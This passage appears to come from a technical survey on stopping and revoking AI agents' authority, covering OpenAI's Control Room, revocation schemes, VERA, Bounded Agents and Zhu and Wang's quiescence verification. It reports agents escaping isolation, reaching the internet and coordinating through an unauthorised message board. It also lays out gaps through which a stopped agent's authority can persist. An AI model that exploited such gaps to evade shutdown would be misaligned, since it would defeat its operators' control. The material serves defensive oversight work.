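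*Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization* reports tests only in trading, where a local gateway refused stale actions before they reached a simulated broker. The tests show that the software works as designed in that setting. In other systems, the protection would depend on whether the receiving service can check the numbers and make its change in a single step, as with the commit-time checks in the previous section.

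### OpenAI's Control Room

On 9 November 2026, OpenAI announced a large deployed system of online checks. *Control Room* describes a central service that tracks every workload that uses a model in the company's research infrastructure, including agents in training and evaluation runs. The service can stop any of these workloads by withdrawing its permission to get model output.

ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Develops AI Kill Switch For Rogue Models* (2026) describes how Control Room can stop a job. The job first registers with Control Room, which links it to an approved safety case and returns a job identifier. The job attaches this identifier to every request for model output. Before answering a request, the inference engine, which runs the model, checks with Control Room whether the job may continue. If a person or a monitoring system has ordered a stop, Control Room denies permission and the engine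 refuses the request.

Diario TI's *OpenAI ya puede cortar en 35 segundos cualquier experimento con sus modelos* explains that one job may use several models on different engines, and one engine may serve several jobs. Shutting down one engine could therefore interrupt unrelated work and still leave the intended job running on another. The identifier lets an operator stop one job on every engine at once.

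*Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) reports that OpenAI put the check in the inference layer because many people write research code and change it often, which makes it an unsuitable place for critical protections. The inference layer has fewer, more uniform code paths. According to Diario TI, OpenAI also sweeps continuously for engines started without Control Room. These sweeps are necessary because a stopped job could keep running on any engine that doesn't make the check.

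A stop can take up to 35 seconds. OpenAI defines this as the maximum time from when Control Room receives the order until the job can make no further progress, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI’s new kill switch can stop ‘rogue’ AI models in 35 seconds*. The delay comes from a cache of permissions, which OpenAI uses to handle the volume of requests. The company says it is working to reduce the delay to zero.

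The job's own code keeps running after the stop. It can request more output, but the engines reject the requests, so the model can't choose another action. The code can still act on output it already has. In the deployment example, the agent called the tool at 18:00 and the tool needs nothing more from the model, so a stop of this kind at 18:04 would not prevent the publication at 18:10. To prevent it, the operator would also have to withdraw the deployment token or have a gate block the request. Someone must also prevent the stopped workload from registering again under a new identifier.

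The performance figures come from OpenAI. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* notes that the company has published no independent test results and no figures on how often it has used the system or stopped jobs because of false alarms. Control Room covers only research. OpenAI says it can already take down models quickly on its customer platform, but Diario TI notes that the company gives no times for this.

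The 35 seconds also exclude the time needed to decide to stop a session. In September 2026, an agent in an OpenAI training run reached the internet from its isolated environment, and the company needed two and a half hours to stop it (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online*). A monitor had raised an alert within 15 minutes, according to Diario TI, and a person began to review it three minutes later. But the automatic stop that OpenAI expected didn't happen, and there was confusion about whether the run should end. Someone then stopped it by hand.

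If the reviewer had been able to order a stop through Control Room immediately, it would have taken effect within 35 seconds. At one action per second, the session could have taken at most 35 more actions, compared with about 9,000 in two and a half hours. But Control Room can't shorten a disagreement about whether to stop, and the session can keep acting while people decide, so a team estimating its full exposure should measure from the alert.

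### Failing closed

A check fails closed if the system refuses requests when the check is unavailable, and fails open if the system lets them through. Control Room fails closed, so the engines refuse all requests while the service is down, whether the cause is a fault or sabotage. At the time of the announcement, this rule covered research with OpenAI's frontier models. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* reports that the company planned to extend the rule to the rest of its research within days.

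The main advantage of failing closed is that nobody can escape the check by disabling it. If an agent crashes the service that runs the check, even by accident, the agent stops too, whereas in a system that failed open it could keep running after an operator had ordered it to stop.

It also stops everyone else. Control services do fail. OpenAI's *High error rates in gpt-4.1-mini API and ChatGPT Search* (2025) describes a faulty code change to control servers that mainly managed low-priority work but also managed some of the models customers were using. One model's API was less reliable for about 20 minutes, and ChatGPT search had more errors for about 35 minutes. This was not a Control Room failure, but it shows how a fault in a shared control system can spread to services that few people associate with it.

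Caching permissions for 35 seconds can delay a stop, but it could also let jobs continue through an outage of a few seconds, depending on how the engines handle the failure. If OpenAI removes the delay by checking every request afresh, even a brief fault in the service could interrupt every job, so the service would have to be more reliable than it needs to be now.

People can also be slow to revoke credentials when doing so would interrupt a service. *TWCA*, a Mozilla incident report on a certificate authority, describes certificates that listed their holders' details in the wrong order. Some customers used these certificates in critical applications and couldn't publish updated apps in time. The report argues that revoking the certificates would have interrupted services for many users, and that rushing out replacements without the usual testing might have carried greater risks. The delay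 probably did little harm, since only the order of the details was wrong. But an operator would face the same pressure to delay revoking a stolen credential that dozens of agents share. Giving each session its own credential makes revocation less disruptive, so operators have less reason to put it off.

Companies may still accept a long interruption if they consider the risk serious enough. Before introducing Control Room, OpenAI kept a significant number of research workloads paused until it could move them to environments that met stricter security requirements. A research laboratory can do this more easily than a hospital or payment company, where an outage may itself cause harm.

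The rule can differ by action. During an outage, a runtime could let an agent keep reading public documents on a permission the issuer confirmed within the last ten minutes, but refuse payments and deployments without a fresh check. The team can use the exposure formula to decide how many harmless actions to allow.

Half-finished work needs separate planning. If a session loses its permission midway through a database change, the runtime can hold a narrow permission that the agent can use only to finish or reverse that change. An operator should be able to revoke that permission too.

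## Delegated and shared work: what ends when one grant is withdrawn

Revoking a session's token stops whatever the session does with that token. But a session that has run for days has usually delegated some of its authority to subagents, jobs or services. Suppose the session with permission to deploy has started a subagent to run tests and obtained a narrower token for it, scheduled a nightly rebuild, and given the build service a callback, which is an address to contact when a build is ready. If an operator revokes the session's own token at 18:04, the subagent's token, the scheduled rebuild and the callback may all still work at 18:10.

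### How authority spreads

The subagent has its own token, and only some authorization servers cancel it along with the original. The scheduler checked the session's permission when it accepted the nightly job and may never check again. The callback starts new work with the receiving program's permissions whenever the build service uses it. A service that has already prepared a change may complete it without checking the token again.

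Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, use "carrier" for anything that can keep, pass on or exercise authority in this way. Their list also includes queued messages, retries and reservations. Revoking the first credential closes only one carrier, so the operator has to find the others and decide which to end.

A runtime can make the search easier by limiting delegation from the start. *Overlaying Governance* (2026) models delegation on contract law and lets an agent pass on part of the authority it has received. A grant can carry conditions, such as allowing an agent to read a mailbox only from inside the company's network. It can also limit how many times the authority can be passed on. With a maximum depth of one, the session's subagent could not pass the deployment permission to a subagent of its own.

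### Eight ways to revoke

Long before AI agents existed, database designers had to decide what should end when a permission is withdrawn, because database users can often pass their permissions on to others. *Revocations* (Hagström, Jajodia and colleagues, 2001) classified the possible answers by three choices, which *Postulates for Revocation Schemes* (Cramer and Casini, 2017) describes and criticises.

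Propagation determines how far down the chain a revocation reaches. A local revocation takes the permission from one recipient, while a global one also takes it from everyone who received it through that recipient. Dominance matters when the recipient has the same permission from someone else. A weak revocation leaves the other grants alone, while a strong one overrides those from givers whose own authority depends on the revoker. Resilience determines whether the revocation lasts. If the revoker deletes the grant, someone else can issue it again. If the revoker adds a negative grant, it also blocks new grants until the revoker lifts it. Two options for each of these three choices give eight schemes.

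For example, an owner gives a planning agent permission to deploy. The planner passes that permission to a reviewer and a worker. The reviewer also passes it to the worker, and the worker passes it to a helper.

```
owner -> planner -> worker -> helper
         planner -> reviewer -> worker
```

The planner now revokes the worker's permission.

| Type of revocation | Worker | Helper |
|---|---|---|
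| Weak, local or global | Keeps the permission | Keeps the permission |
| Strong and local | Loses it | Keeps it |
| Strong and global | Loses it | Loses it |

After a weak revocation, the worker still has the reviewer's grant, so the helper keeps its permission too. A strong revocation overrides the reviewer's grant because the reviewer's own permission comes only from the planner. If the owner had also given the reviewer the permission directly, the planner could not override the reviewer's grant. A strong local revocation would leave the helper with a permission from a worker that no longer has one, so the system gives the helper a replacement grant from the planner. If the planner only deleted grants, the reviewer could immediately restore the worker's permission. A negative grant would prevent the reviewer from doing this.

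The right scheme depends on the reason for the revocation. Cramer and Casini give two examples: if an employee moves to another job, the grants they made earlier should stand, but if a user has abused their rights, the grants they made should be withdrawn. Likewise, a runtime might keep the helpers of a subagent that has finished its part of the work, but stop those of a subagent that followed malicious instructions on a web page.

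Vertica's *Privilege ownership chains* describes a database that works much like the weak global scheme. If a user loses the right to pass on a privilege, the grants that user made to others are also revoked. But someone who received the same privilege from several grantors generally keeps it until all of them have revoked it.

The 2001 definitions also have faults that matter for agents. In an example adapted from Cramer and Casini, the owner has granted a permission to both a planner and a worker. The planner then grants the worker the same permission at about the same time as the owner performs a strong global deletion of the planner's rights. The worker keeps its permission if the owner acts first but loses it if the planner does, even though the owner had granted it directly and never meant to take it back. Agents can issue grants within milliseconds of a revocation, so network delay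 could determine whether the worker keeps its permission.

Negative grants have a more serious fault. Cramer, Van Hertum and colleagues show in *Resilient Delegation Revocation with Precedence for Predecessors is NP-Complete* that under the 2001 rules, someone can get access even though every chain of grants leading to them includes a party that has explicitly barred them, because the rules count an inactive chain as support. A safe definition exists, but working out who has access under it is NP-complete, so no known method is fast on every large graph. The problem becomes easier if chains have a maximum length or the parties form a simple tree, which is another reason to limit how far agents can delegate.

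### One worker with two grants

Suppose a company runs one deployment worker for several teams. Grant A, from the product team, lets the worker publish builds that the session requests. Grant B, from the operations team, lets it publish security patches. At 18:00 the session asks the worker to publish build 214, and the request joins a queue that also contains an urgent patch from operations. At 18:04 the product team withdraws grant A.

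If the runtime ends everything below grant A, it shuts down the worker, and the patch doesn't go out even though nobody withdrew permission for it.

If the runtime lets the worker keep running because grant B is still valid, the worker will publish build 214 when it reaches that request. The deployment service has no grounds to refuse, since the request comes from a known worker with a valid credential. The worker has then used grant A's withdrawn authority as if it came from grant B, which Zhu and Wang describe as laundering.

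The 2001 schemes don't solve this because they only determine whether the worker keeps a permission. The runtime must also track which grant each piece of work depends on.

### Sufficient sets and the atomic switch

Zhu and Wang's remedy is to keep two records for each piece of live work. The first lists every minimal sufficient set of grants, meaning a set that authorises the work but would no longer do so if any one grant were removed. The second identifies the set in use.

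If the set in use includes the withdrawn grant, the work must end unless the runtime can switch it to another set. For a piece of work x and a withdrawn grant a, a switch to the set W′ requires

W′ ∈ Σ(x), a ∉ W′ and Current(x, W′)

Σ(x) lists the minimal sufficient sets for x. The new set must be on that list, exclude the withdrawn grant, and contain only grants that are still current.

| Sufficient sets on record | Set in use | After the withdrawal of grant A |
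|---|---|---|
| {A}, {B} | {A} | May continue after a switch to {B} |
| {A}, {B} | {B} | Continues without a switch |
| {A, B} | {A, B} | Must end |
| {A, C}, {B, C} | {A, C} | May continue after a switch to {B, C} |

The first two rows mean "A or B", since either grant is enough. The third means "A and B", as with a payment that needs approval from both the finance team and the project's owner. A runtime that recorded only "grants: A, B" could not distinguish these cases. If it treated either grant as enough, it could make the payment with one approval. If it required both, it would stop work that one team had the right to continue.

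Only grant A authorizes build 214, because grant B covers only security patches. With A withdrawn, the runtime ends the build request. The patch is authorized by B, so it goes out as planned, and the worker keeps running.

Suppose the worker is also running a vulnerability scan that either team may order, and the scan started under grant A. The runtime may switch the scan to grant B, but it must authorise the scan again and replace the old set of grants with the new one in a single indivisible step. If it checked grant B and then updated the record separately, the operations team could withdraw grant B in between, and the scan would continue with no valid grant.

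The remaining operation and its permitted effects must stay the same, so the scan cannot acquire grant B's right to publish patches during the switch. Each switch produces a receipt that the runtime can use only once. The same step must explicitly cover the scan's subagents, or each subagent needs its own receipt. Grants also have epochs, so a version of grant B that the operations team has replaced doesn't qualify. Zhu and Wang's test program, which has one case of each kind, allowed a switch for "A or B" and refused work that needed both grants but presented only grant B.

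Even when these conditions allow work to continue, there may be good reason to stop it. For example, the product team may have withdrawn grant A because the scan was overloading its servers, and switching to grant B would let the overload continue. To stop the scan under any grant, an operator should cancel the scan itself and block new requests for it.

### VERA: which agents lose their authority

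Liu, Yu and Jiang (2026), in *VERA*, also want to withdraw one grant without stopping agents that have another. VERA represents agents as points in a graph and each delegation as an arrow, or edge. An agent is authorised if at least one chain of valid edges reaches it from a trusted starting point, or root. If someone withdraws edge e from graph G, the agents that lose their authority are

T(e, G) = reach(G) \ reach(G \ {e})

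When a grant is withdrawn, the agents that lose authority are those that some chain of grants reached before the withdrawal and none reaches afterwards. A program can find them by searching the graph of grants twice, once with the withdrawn grant and once without it. For 2,000 agents, the calculation took about two milliseconds, and checking the signatures on the evidence took nearly half a second. The runtime does this when a withdrawal arrives, not at every tool call.

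Two simpler methods give wrong answers. In the graph with the planner and the reviewer, a tree cascade would end both the worker and the helper when the planner withdrew its grant to the worker, even though the reviewer's grant remained. A company that traces grants only through its own records may fail to end permissions that should end. If the worker had passed its permission to an agent at another company, that agent would keep it even after the worker had lost every grant.

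When several grants are withdrawn at once, a runtime that assesses each withdrawal separately against the original graph can miss agents that have lost their authority. Suppose the planner and the reviewer both withdraw their grants to the worker. Each withdrawal appears harmless because the other grant is still in the graph, so the runtime ends nothing, although the worker has no grant left. Liu and colleagues tried this shortcut on about 40,000 batches of withdrawals in random graphs, and it missed agents in 21 per cent of cases on average. The mistake is most likely in an emergency, when an operator withdraws many grants together. The runtime can avoid it by removing all the withdrawn edges before working out who has lost authority.

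Liu and colleagues also replayed delegations from 25 combinations of workflow and input in the agent framework LangGraph. In 13 of them, at least one agent had grants from more than one parent. Across 1,960 withdrawals, a tree cascade ended exactly the right agents 35.7 per cent of the time, and a cascade within one company's records did so 49 per cent of the time. In 320 withdrawals where a shared agent had another grant, VERA always kept the agent, while the tree cascade always ended it.

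VERA's perfect score is unsurprising because its own formula defines the right answer. The other methods' failure rates depend on the workflows, which were controlled examples rather than production traffic. The workflows show that shared agents are easy to produce in an ordinary framework, but not how common they are in practice.

VERA would correctly keep the deployment worker after grant A is withdrawn, because grant B still supports it. But it doesn't track which grant the queued request for build 214 uses, so it can't prevent the laundering. Its formula also covers only "A or B", so work that needs both grants would require a different formula.

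### Bounded Agents: what a delegate can do

In *Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026), permissions can only shrink and prohibitions can only accumulate along a chain from user to agent to subagent. If a session may read files and deploy, and a subagent's role allows it to deploy and send email, the subagent may only deploy. A subagent also inherits its parent's spent budget, so if the session may make three irreversible changes and has made two, a new subagent can make at most one. A subagent that keeps working after a withdrawal therefore has no more authority than its parent had when delegating the work.

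A gateway outside the model records the session's actions and blocks prohibited combinations. For example, a session that has read a confidential document can't then send an external email, even if it has permission for both.

The survey *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) groups VERA and Bounded Agents together because both track whether delegated authority is still valid. However, the two preserve different things and need different records.

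| | VERA | Bounded Agents |
|---|---|---|
| What it preserves | Agents that still have another valid chain of grants | Limits on each delegate and bans on combinations of actions |
| What it must record | Signed delegations, the grants each agent has accepted, a list of all authorised agents, and a log of withdrawals | The chain of delegates, their permissions and spent budgets, the session's past actions, and evidence for each action |
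| What the tests covered | Withdrawals, and forged or incomplete records | Attempts to exceed or misuse grants |

Muruaga ran 99 test scenarios with delegation chains of two to eight steps, and the gateway gave the expected answer in all of them. In another test, the program inserted an attacker's tool call into the agent's work, as if the attacker had taken over the model. Attempts to steal data succeeded in 75 to 100 per cent of cases without the gateway, depending on the setting, and in none with it. With the gateway, agents completed 8.6 percentage points fewer tasks, even when a simulated person approved actions that needed approval.

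The results also depend on a complete list of prohibited combinations. On a separate benchmark, removing one pair from the list let 39.9 per cent of data-theft attempts through. The categories of delegation test that Muruaga lists include expired permissions but not the withdrawal of a live grant, so these tests give little evidence of what a subagent could still do after 18:04.

Because the gateway keeps a separate history for each session, an agent can read a confidential document in one session and send it out in another, a gap Muruaga acknowledges. The same gap could arise if the runtime started a new session when it moved the vulnerability scan from grant A to grant B, because the gateway would lose the record of what the scan had already read. The runtime should therefore carry the history over to the new session.

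### When another company has the records

All these designs need good records of delegation, which may be unrealistic to expect once work crosses company boundaries. A supplier's agent may start its own subagents, and the supplier may have no system for recording them or may not want customers to know about them.

This difficulty remains in the designs. VERA's answer is exact only for the delegations and withdrawals that the checking party has received. VERA also requires the participating companies to sign a common list of authorised agents, and assumes that none of them signs contradictory records. It can prove the result of a withdrawal without sending the whole graph, but in tests the proofs were about two-thirds the size of the full record. A supplier would therefore have to reveal much of how its agents work together.

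Zhu and Wang assume that the records include every sufficient set and every service the work can reach. They prove that if a service can neither list its outstanding work nor block it, no outside observer can always tell whether the withdrawn authority still has any effect. In that case, their system reports the result as indeterminate.

Even with perfect records, news of a withdrawal may arrive late. UCAN is a system that lets people and programs pass on permissions without a central server. It allows revocations to spread gradually through a network, but with no guarantee of when they will arrive. If a resource has a single location, the revoker can notify that location directly and get confirmation within a known time.

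The company that owns the deployment service can require each request to identify the set of grants it relies on, and refuse any request with a missing or outdated set. It can do this without a full history of the supplier's subagents. Poor records at the supplier would then mostly cause the service to refuse legitimate work, which gives the supplier a reason to improve them.

The service must still verify that the grants cover the requested action. Otherwise, a careless or dishonest supplier could label the request for build 214 with grant B. If grant B covers only security patches, the service can reject the mislabeled request. If both grants cover the same actions, the service can't determine from the request alone whether the supplier validly switched grants or only changed the label.

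Giving each grant its own worker and credential avoids much of this problem. The company then runs more workers and loses some of the efficiency of sharing, but it can shut down everything under grant A without stopping the operations team's patch. This is probably the better choice for payments and deployments when a supplier can't provide reliable records. The supplier's subagents have to be separate too, since two workers that hand their jobs to the same subagent would recreate the problem.

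## When authority counts as withdrawn

When the product team withdraws grant A at 18:04, it will want to know when the withdrawal is complete. Zhu and Wang describe an operator who receives a successful reply to a cancellation, revokes the session's token and sees its process exit. Before the cancellation, the session had made a reservation with an outside service and queued a message. A remote worker can still pick up the message and turn the reservation into an effect, so the operator would be wrong to report that the authority is gone.

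### Five claims about a stop

An operator can make stronger or weaker claims about the same stop. The table orders these claims from weakest to strongest. Each claim includes those above it, and the right-hand column shows how the next claim down could be false even if the claim in that row is true.

| Claim | How the next claim could still be false |
|---|---|
| The runtime has acknowledged the stop | Controller A keeps its right to command, so its next "deploy" starts the work again |
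| The runtime accepts no new commands under grant A | The agent is still working on an earlier command and obtains a new deployment token for a subagent |
| No issuer creates new authority under grant A | The build tool publishes at 18:10 with a token it obtained at 18:00 |
| No gate admits new effects under grant A | The deployment service accepted build 214 at 18:03 and is still installing it, and the operator has no record of this |
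| Someone has accounted for all in-flight work | |

Revoking the session's token doesn't fully support even the third claim, because a subagent may be able to exchange its own token for new ones.

The difference between the last two claims matters most when someone has to repair the damage or finish the job. Suppose the session was paying an invoice when the operator withdrew its grant. Every gate now blocks new payments, so the operator can say that nothing new will start. But if the bank accepted the payment just before the withdrawal and the operator assumes it didn't, the next session will pay the invoice again.

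### Quiescence, step by step

Zhu and Wang's definition of quiescence corresponds to the last claim. It applies to one grant and one withdrawal at a time, so the shared deployment worker can carry on with the operations team's patches while grant A reaches quiescence. Their procedure has five parts:

1. **Retire the epoch.** A single transaction in a durable ledger marks the grant's epoch, say 7, as retired and raises the number to 8. It also fixes a list of the services, gates and message channels that work under the grant can reach, and a list of the messages already sent under epoch 7. From then on, the issuer refuses to create, pass on or enlarge authority under epoch 7. Epoch 8 grants nothing until someone approves a new grant.
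2. **Install a fence at every gate.** Each gate verifies the ledger entry and then refuses anything that relies on epoch 7.
3. **List everything that can still carry the old authority.** These are the carriers described earlier, such as tokens, timers and reservations. The runtime can keep work that it has switched to another sufficient set of grants. Everything else must have finished, have lost every way of causing an effect, or have a receipt for an effect that a gate admitted before its fence.
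4. **Match each message sent with one final outcome.**
5. **Combine signed reports from all the services.** A verifier, which is separate from the program that coordinates the shutdown, issues a certificate only if the reports are complete and agree.

The order of the steps matters at each service. A service has to install its fence before it lists its outstanding work, since otherwise a new job could arrive behind the search. The definition puts two conditions on every gate p:

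c ≺ b_p

k ≺ b_p ≺ receipt(k)

Here c is the ledger entry, b_p is the gate's fence, and k is any effect admitted by the gate under the retired epoch that was still open when the ledger entry took effect or came later. The symbol ≺ means "comes before". So the gate installs its fence after learning of the withdrawal, every such effect precedes the fence, and each one has a receipt written after the fence. If a gate admits any effect under epoch 7 after its fence, the grant has not reached quiescence, and no later report can change that.

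### Effects that slip in before the fence

As with a takeover, a request can reach the deployment service after the ledger entry but before the service has learned of the withdrawal.

| Time | Event | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 18:04:00 | The ledger retires epoch 7 | The issuer grants nothing more under epoch 7 |
| 18:04:01 | Build 214, marked 7, reaches the deployment service | The service admits it |
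| 18:04:02 | The service verifies the ledger entry and installs its fence | |
| 18:04:03 | Build 215, marked 7, reaches the service | The service refuses it |
| 18:04:04 | The service writes a receipt for build 214 | |

Zhu and Wang don't treat the admission at 18:04:01 as a violation, but they require an exact record of it. The receipt identifies the withdrawal, the operation, its effect and the set of grants it relied on. It also gives the positions of the admission and the fence in the service's own log, so the service can write it only after the fence is in place. Each receipt covers one effect, so the receipt for build 214 doesn't cover build 215.

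The verifier uses only the service's own log to determine whether build 214 came before the fence. It never compares a position in that log with a position in the ledger, because the two machines number their events separately and those numbers have no common order. This also avoids the disputes about clocks that arise with leases.

One transaction covering the ledger and every gate would remove the gap, but a single unreachable service could then block every withdrawal. Retiring the epoch first at least stops the authority from spreading while the fences are being set up.

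The certificate doesn't show how quickly the stop took effect. If the last fence is installed an hour after the ledger entry, the grant can still reach quiescence, but with a longer list of receipts. The exposure formula from the discussion of credentials therefore still applies, and it makes sense to install fences first where the effects are hardest to undo.

### Two empty queues and a message between them

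Suppose the build service finishes its work under grant A, sends a request to the deployment service, and correctly reports that it has nothing left to do. A moment later, before the request arrives, the deployment service correctly reports the same. The request then arrives and creates new work. Accurate reports of empty queues from every service therefore don't prove that the work has ended.

Zhu and Wang give every message between services a unique name. The sender records each message once, and the message must have exactly one of three outcomes: a listed piece of work accepted it, a fence refused it, or it passed a deadline that the receiver enforces. If a piece of work accepted the message, the records must also account for that work. Because each name is unique, the verifier can detect a lost message even if a duplicate makes the totals match.

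The procedure also requires that nobody create a new message under epoch 7 after the ledger entry, although messages already sent may still arrive. This makes the list finite, but the requirement is hard to meet. A service that accepts a request at 18:04:01 can't quietly pass part of it to a supplier at 18:04:02. In practice, services would have to register each handover with the issuer before making it.

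Reports can arrive in any order, and a repeated report changes nothing. If a service signs two contradictory reports, the verifier keeps both as evidence of a conflict, and a later copy of one can't replace the other.

### Quiescent, not quiescent and indeterminate

The verifier gives one of three verdicts. "Quiescent" means it has everything the definition requires. "Not quiescent" means it has found a specific problem, such as a live job, an effect admitted after a fence, or a message with no outcome. "Indeterminate" means it has found no such problem but lacks the evidence to rule one out.

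A known problem takes priority over missing evidence. Suppose a supplier is unreachable and the company's own scheduler still lists the nightly rebuild. The verdict is "not quiescent", because the rebuild alone is enough to rule out quiescence. Once the operator deletes the rebuild, the verdict is "indeterminate" until the supplier responds.

The distinction determines the operator's next step. If a job is still running, someone has to stop it, but if a report is missing, someone has to obtain it or isolate the service.

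A timeout can't turn either of these verdicts into "quiescent". If the supplier hasn't replied after an hour, the verifier can't determine whether the supplier has finished or has lost its connection halfway through a deployment, just as a runtime can't distinguish a slow controller from a dead one. Zhu and Wang also rule out repeated retries, a majority vote among services and the agent's own statement that it has stopped as grounds for a "quiescent" verdict.

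Unlike a timeout, an enforced deadline can show that authority has been withdrawn, because services refuse requests made after it. If every service that accepts a 15-minute token checks its expiry against a reliable clock, the token is useless after 15 minutes plus an allowance for clock error. The token's expiry does not show what happened to work that a service accepted while the token was valid.

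Because this standard is strict, some withdrawals will never receive a certificate. If a supplier has gone out of business, for example, the verdict can remain indeterminate indefinitely. An operator can still isolate the supplier's service and move on, provided that nobody records that decision as proof that the authority ended.

### The 17-case test

Zhu and Wang built a working version with a ledger stored in files and ran it through 17 cases. The central cases isolate the fence's contribution. In each, a separate worker process schedules an effect. The test program then sends a cancellation and checks that the worker's acknowledgement arrives before the effect does. The worker then presents the effect to the gate anyway.

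| Cases | Set-up | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Cancellation only | The gate admitted the late effect |
| 1 | Cancellation and ledger entry | The gate admitted the late effect; not quiescent |
| 2 | Cancellation, ledger entry and fence | The gate refused the late effect; quiescent |
| 2 | Fence followed by a restart, or by a request from a process with old data | The gate refused the late effect; quiescent |
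| 1 | Two effects admitted before the fence | Quiescent once both had receipts |
| 1 | Work switched to another current grant | Quiescent, and the work continued |
| 2 | A live job, or a message in transit | Not quiescent |
| 2 | A service that can't report, or a missing fence | Indeterminate |
| 4 | Attempts to misuse certificates, grants or message records | Refused |

Neither cancellation alone nor the ledger entry alone stopped the late effect. The effect was already scheduled in every arm, so the fence made the difference. This is expected given how the gate works, but the ledger-only case shows that an operator could have a durable, correctly recorded revocation and the effect would still happen.

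A second program, which shares no code with the first and has its own list of expected results, checked the records of all 17 cases and agreed on each. It also rejected all 44 records that Zhu and Wang had altered. The entries are linked by hashes, short codes computed from their contents, so careless tampering would be easy to detect. Zhu and Wang therefore recomputed every affected hash after each alteration, so the checker could rely only on the meaning of the events. In one altered record, for example, a message appeared to leave its sender after the ledger had already fixed the list of messages.

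That is good evidence that the checker does more than compare codes. It is weaker evidence that the checker would catch an unanticipated alteration, because the same two researchers devised the procedure, the checker and the alterations.

### What the proofs take for granted

The test involved no outside providers. Names such as MCP and OAuth label types of endpoint in the test program, and the effects were inert records in a local file. The experiment therefore covers only the ledger, the fence and the bookkeeping on one machine. The most ambitious part of the design, combining reports from separate companies, is supported by proofs but was not tested.

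The main proof shows that, under nine assumptions, the verifier issues a certificate only if the grant has reached quiescence. The proof assumes, among other things, that every effect passes a gate, every piece of work records which grants it relies on, the list of services and channels is complete, and no crash undoes a fence. Showing that the certificate will eventually arrive requires two more assumptions, roughly that every service eventually responds and every message eventually has an outcome.

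A complete list of channels is probably the hardest of these to guarantee for a capable agent. Homeland Security Newswire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* describes a July 2026 incident in which agents in OpenAI's internal security tests got around the controls that isolated them from the internet and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. An investigation by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, found that roughly 1,200 agents that should have worked separately had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through an unauthorised message board. Nobody would have put that board on a list of channels. A verifier working from such a list could have received complete, consistent reports and still issued a false certificate, because nothing in the reports would have shown that a channel was missing.

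### Older work on detecting the end of a computation

In 1980, Dijkstra and Scholten published a solution to the problem of the two empty queues for programs that run across many machines, where a computation starts at one process and spreads through messages. Each process acknowledges every message it receives, but it delays acknowledging the message that first set it to work until it is idle and all the messages it sent have been acknowledged. The whole computation has ended when the original process is idle and all its messages have been acknowledged.

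Mattern (1987) developed methods that detect termination by counting messages. Comparing the number sent with the number received can mislead. Processes report at different moments, so the totals can match even when one message is missing from the count of receipts and another from the count of sends. One of his methods therefore repeats the count and declares termination only if the totals from both rounds agree. Zhu and Wang's named messages address the same risk.

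But detecting that a computation has ended is neither sufficient nor necessary for quiescence. At 20:00, every process under grant A may be idle with no message in transit, so a termination detector would correctly report that the computation is over. The authority would still be in force, however, because the scheduler would start the nightly rebuild at 02:00. The shared worker, on the other hand, may never be idle because the operations team keeps giving it patches, even though nothing it does relies on grant A any longer.

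Lee's technical note *From Revocation to Closure* (2026) is closer in subject because it concerns taking AI agents out of service. As Zhu and Wang describe it, the note sorts the evidence into four areas (authority, execution, commitments and operational state), and its verifier checks what an operator submits against a declared standard but doesn't carry out the shutdown. Zhu and Wang's procedure could install the fences and collect the reports, and Lee's verifier could then check the result.

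### A service with no fence and no status query

Santos-Grueiro's *When Does Authorization End?* (2026) distinguishes three things a cooperative service may mean when it reports that a grant is closed. Suppose a company prints and posts letters for the session, and the session has set up a monthly mailing. Future-use closure means that the company accepts no further orders under the grant, though the monthly mailing may continue. Instance-effect closure covers what already exists, so the monthly mailing can no longer produce letters that the policy forbids, but the company may still accept new orders. Lineage closure combines the two. When a supplier reports that a grant is closed, the operator needs to ask which kind of closure it means.

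Suppose instead that the company accepts orders sent with a secret key and answers each with "received", but has no way to check an epoch, cancel an order or show which orders are outstanding. At 18:03 the agent orders 500 notices, and at 18:04 the operator withdraws the grant.

Zhu and Wang's proof about such services considers two situations. In one, the company has posted all the letters and has nothing left to do. In the other, half of them are waiting for the evening run. The operator has the same evidence either way, so any verifier must treat the two alike. If it declares quiescence, it will be wrong whenever letters are still waiting, and if it never does, it will withhold a certificate even when the work is over. This is also true of a cleverer verifier or one that chooses at random. The sound verdict is "indeterminate", and only something new from the company can change it, such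 as a reliable status query, a fence, an enforced deadline or a final receipt.

The operator can narrow the problem by keeping the key in a proxy and sending every order through it. A fence at the proxy can stop new orders from reaching the company, and the proxy's log shows exactly which orders went out. The operator then has one known order for 500 notices to deal with, instead of an open-ended uncertainty about what was ordered.

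It might even be enough for a certificate. Under Zhu and Wang's definition, a gate admits an effect at the last point where anything checks the effect's authority, and later delivery is part of the same effect. If the company will carry out the order once and without further checks, that last point is the proxy. A certificate would then record that the order went out, but not whether anyone posted the letters. This doesn't work for the monthly mailing, where one order leads to many later effects that the proxy never handles, or if the agent has given the company a key to another system. In those cases the verdict stays indeterminate, and the operator should call the company before anyone orders the notices again.

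### What quiescence leaves in place

A certificate doesn't reverse actions that were already admitted. If the deployment service admitted build 214 at 18:04:01, the faulty build may be running on customers' machines when the verifier reports quiescence. Rolling it back requires its own authority, and the session has just lost the authority it would have used. An operator who expects to need a rollback should therefore prepare a narrow grant for it before withdrawing the main one.

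Retiring an epoch also doesn't erase what the agent has learned. If the agent read a customer list under grant A, the list remains in the session's history and can influence what the agent does under grant B. Zhu and Wang's guarantees exclude erasing this information.

They also distinguish quiescence from finishing the work. A database change may be left half done even though every message is matched and every gate is closed. Machinery that a command started can keep moving if stopping it takes another command. Other work can also continue, so a busy server doesn't mean the withdrawal failed.

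Stolen credentials fall outside the definition too. Parnes argues in an opinion piece, *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* (2026), that official American guidance on AI agent incidents leaves victims dangerously exposed. Zhu and Wang's procedure does little for them either. If an agent takes a password from another company, the password doesn't derive from anything the operator granted, so the operator's ledger can't retire it. The victim has to find out that the agent has the password and then revoke it.

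### Drills, official guidance and the proposed kill switch

Practical advice on stopping agents is usually less exact than this. Homeland Security Newswire recommends a stand-down drill, in which an organisation orders an agent to stop, then checks that it has stopped acting and can no longer access systems. It also recommends running the drill with agents working as a team, and giving agents no access to the organisation's systems until it is sure they will obey.

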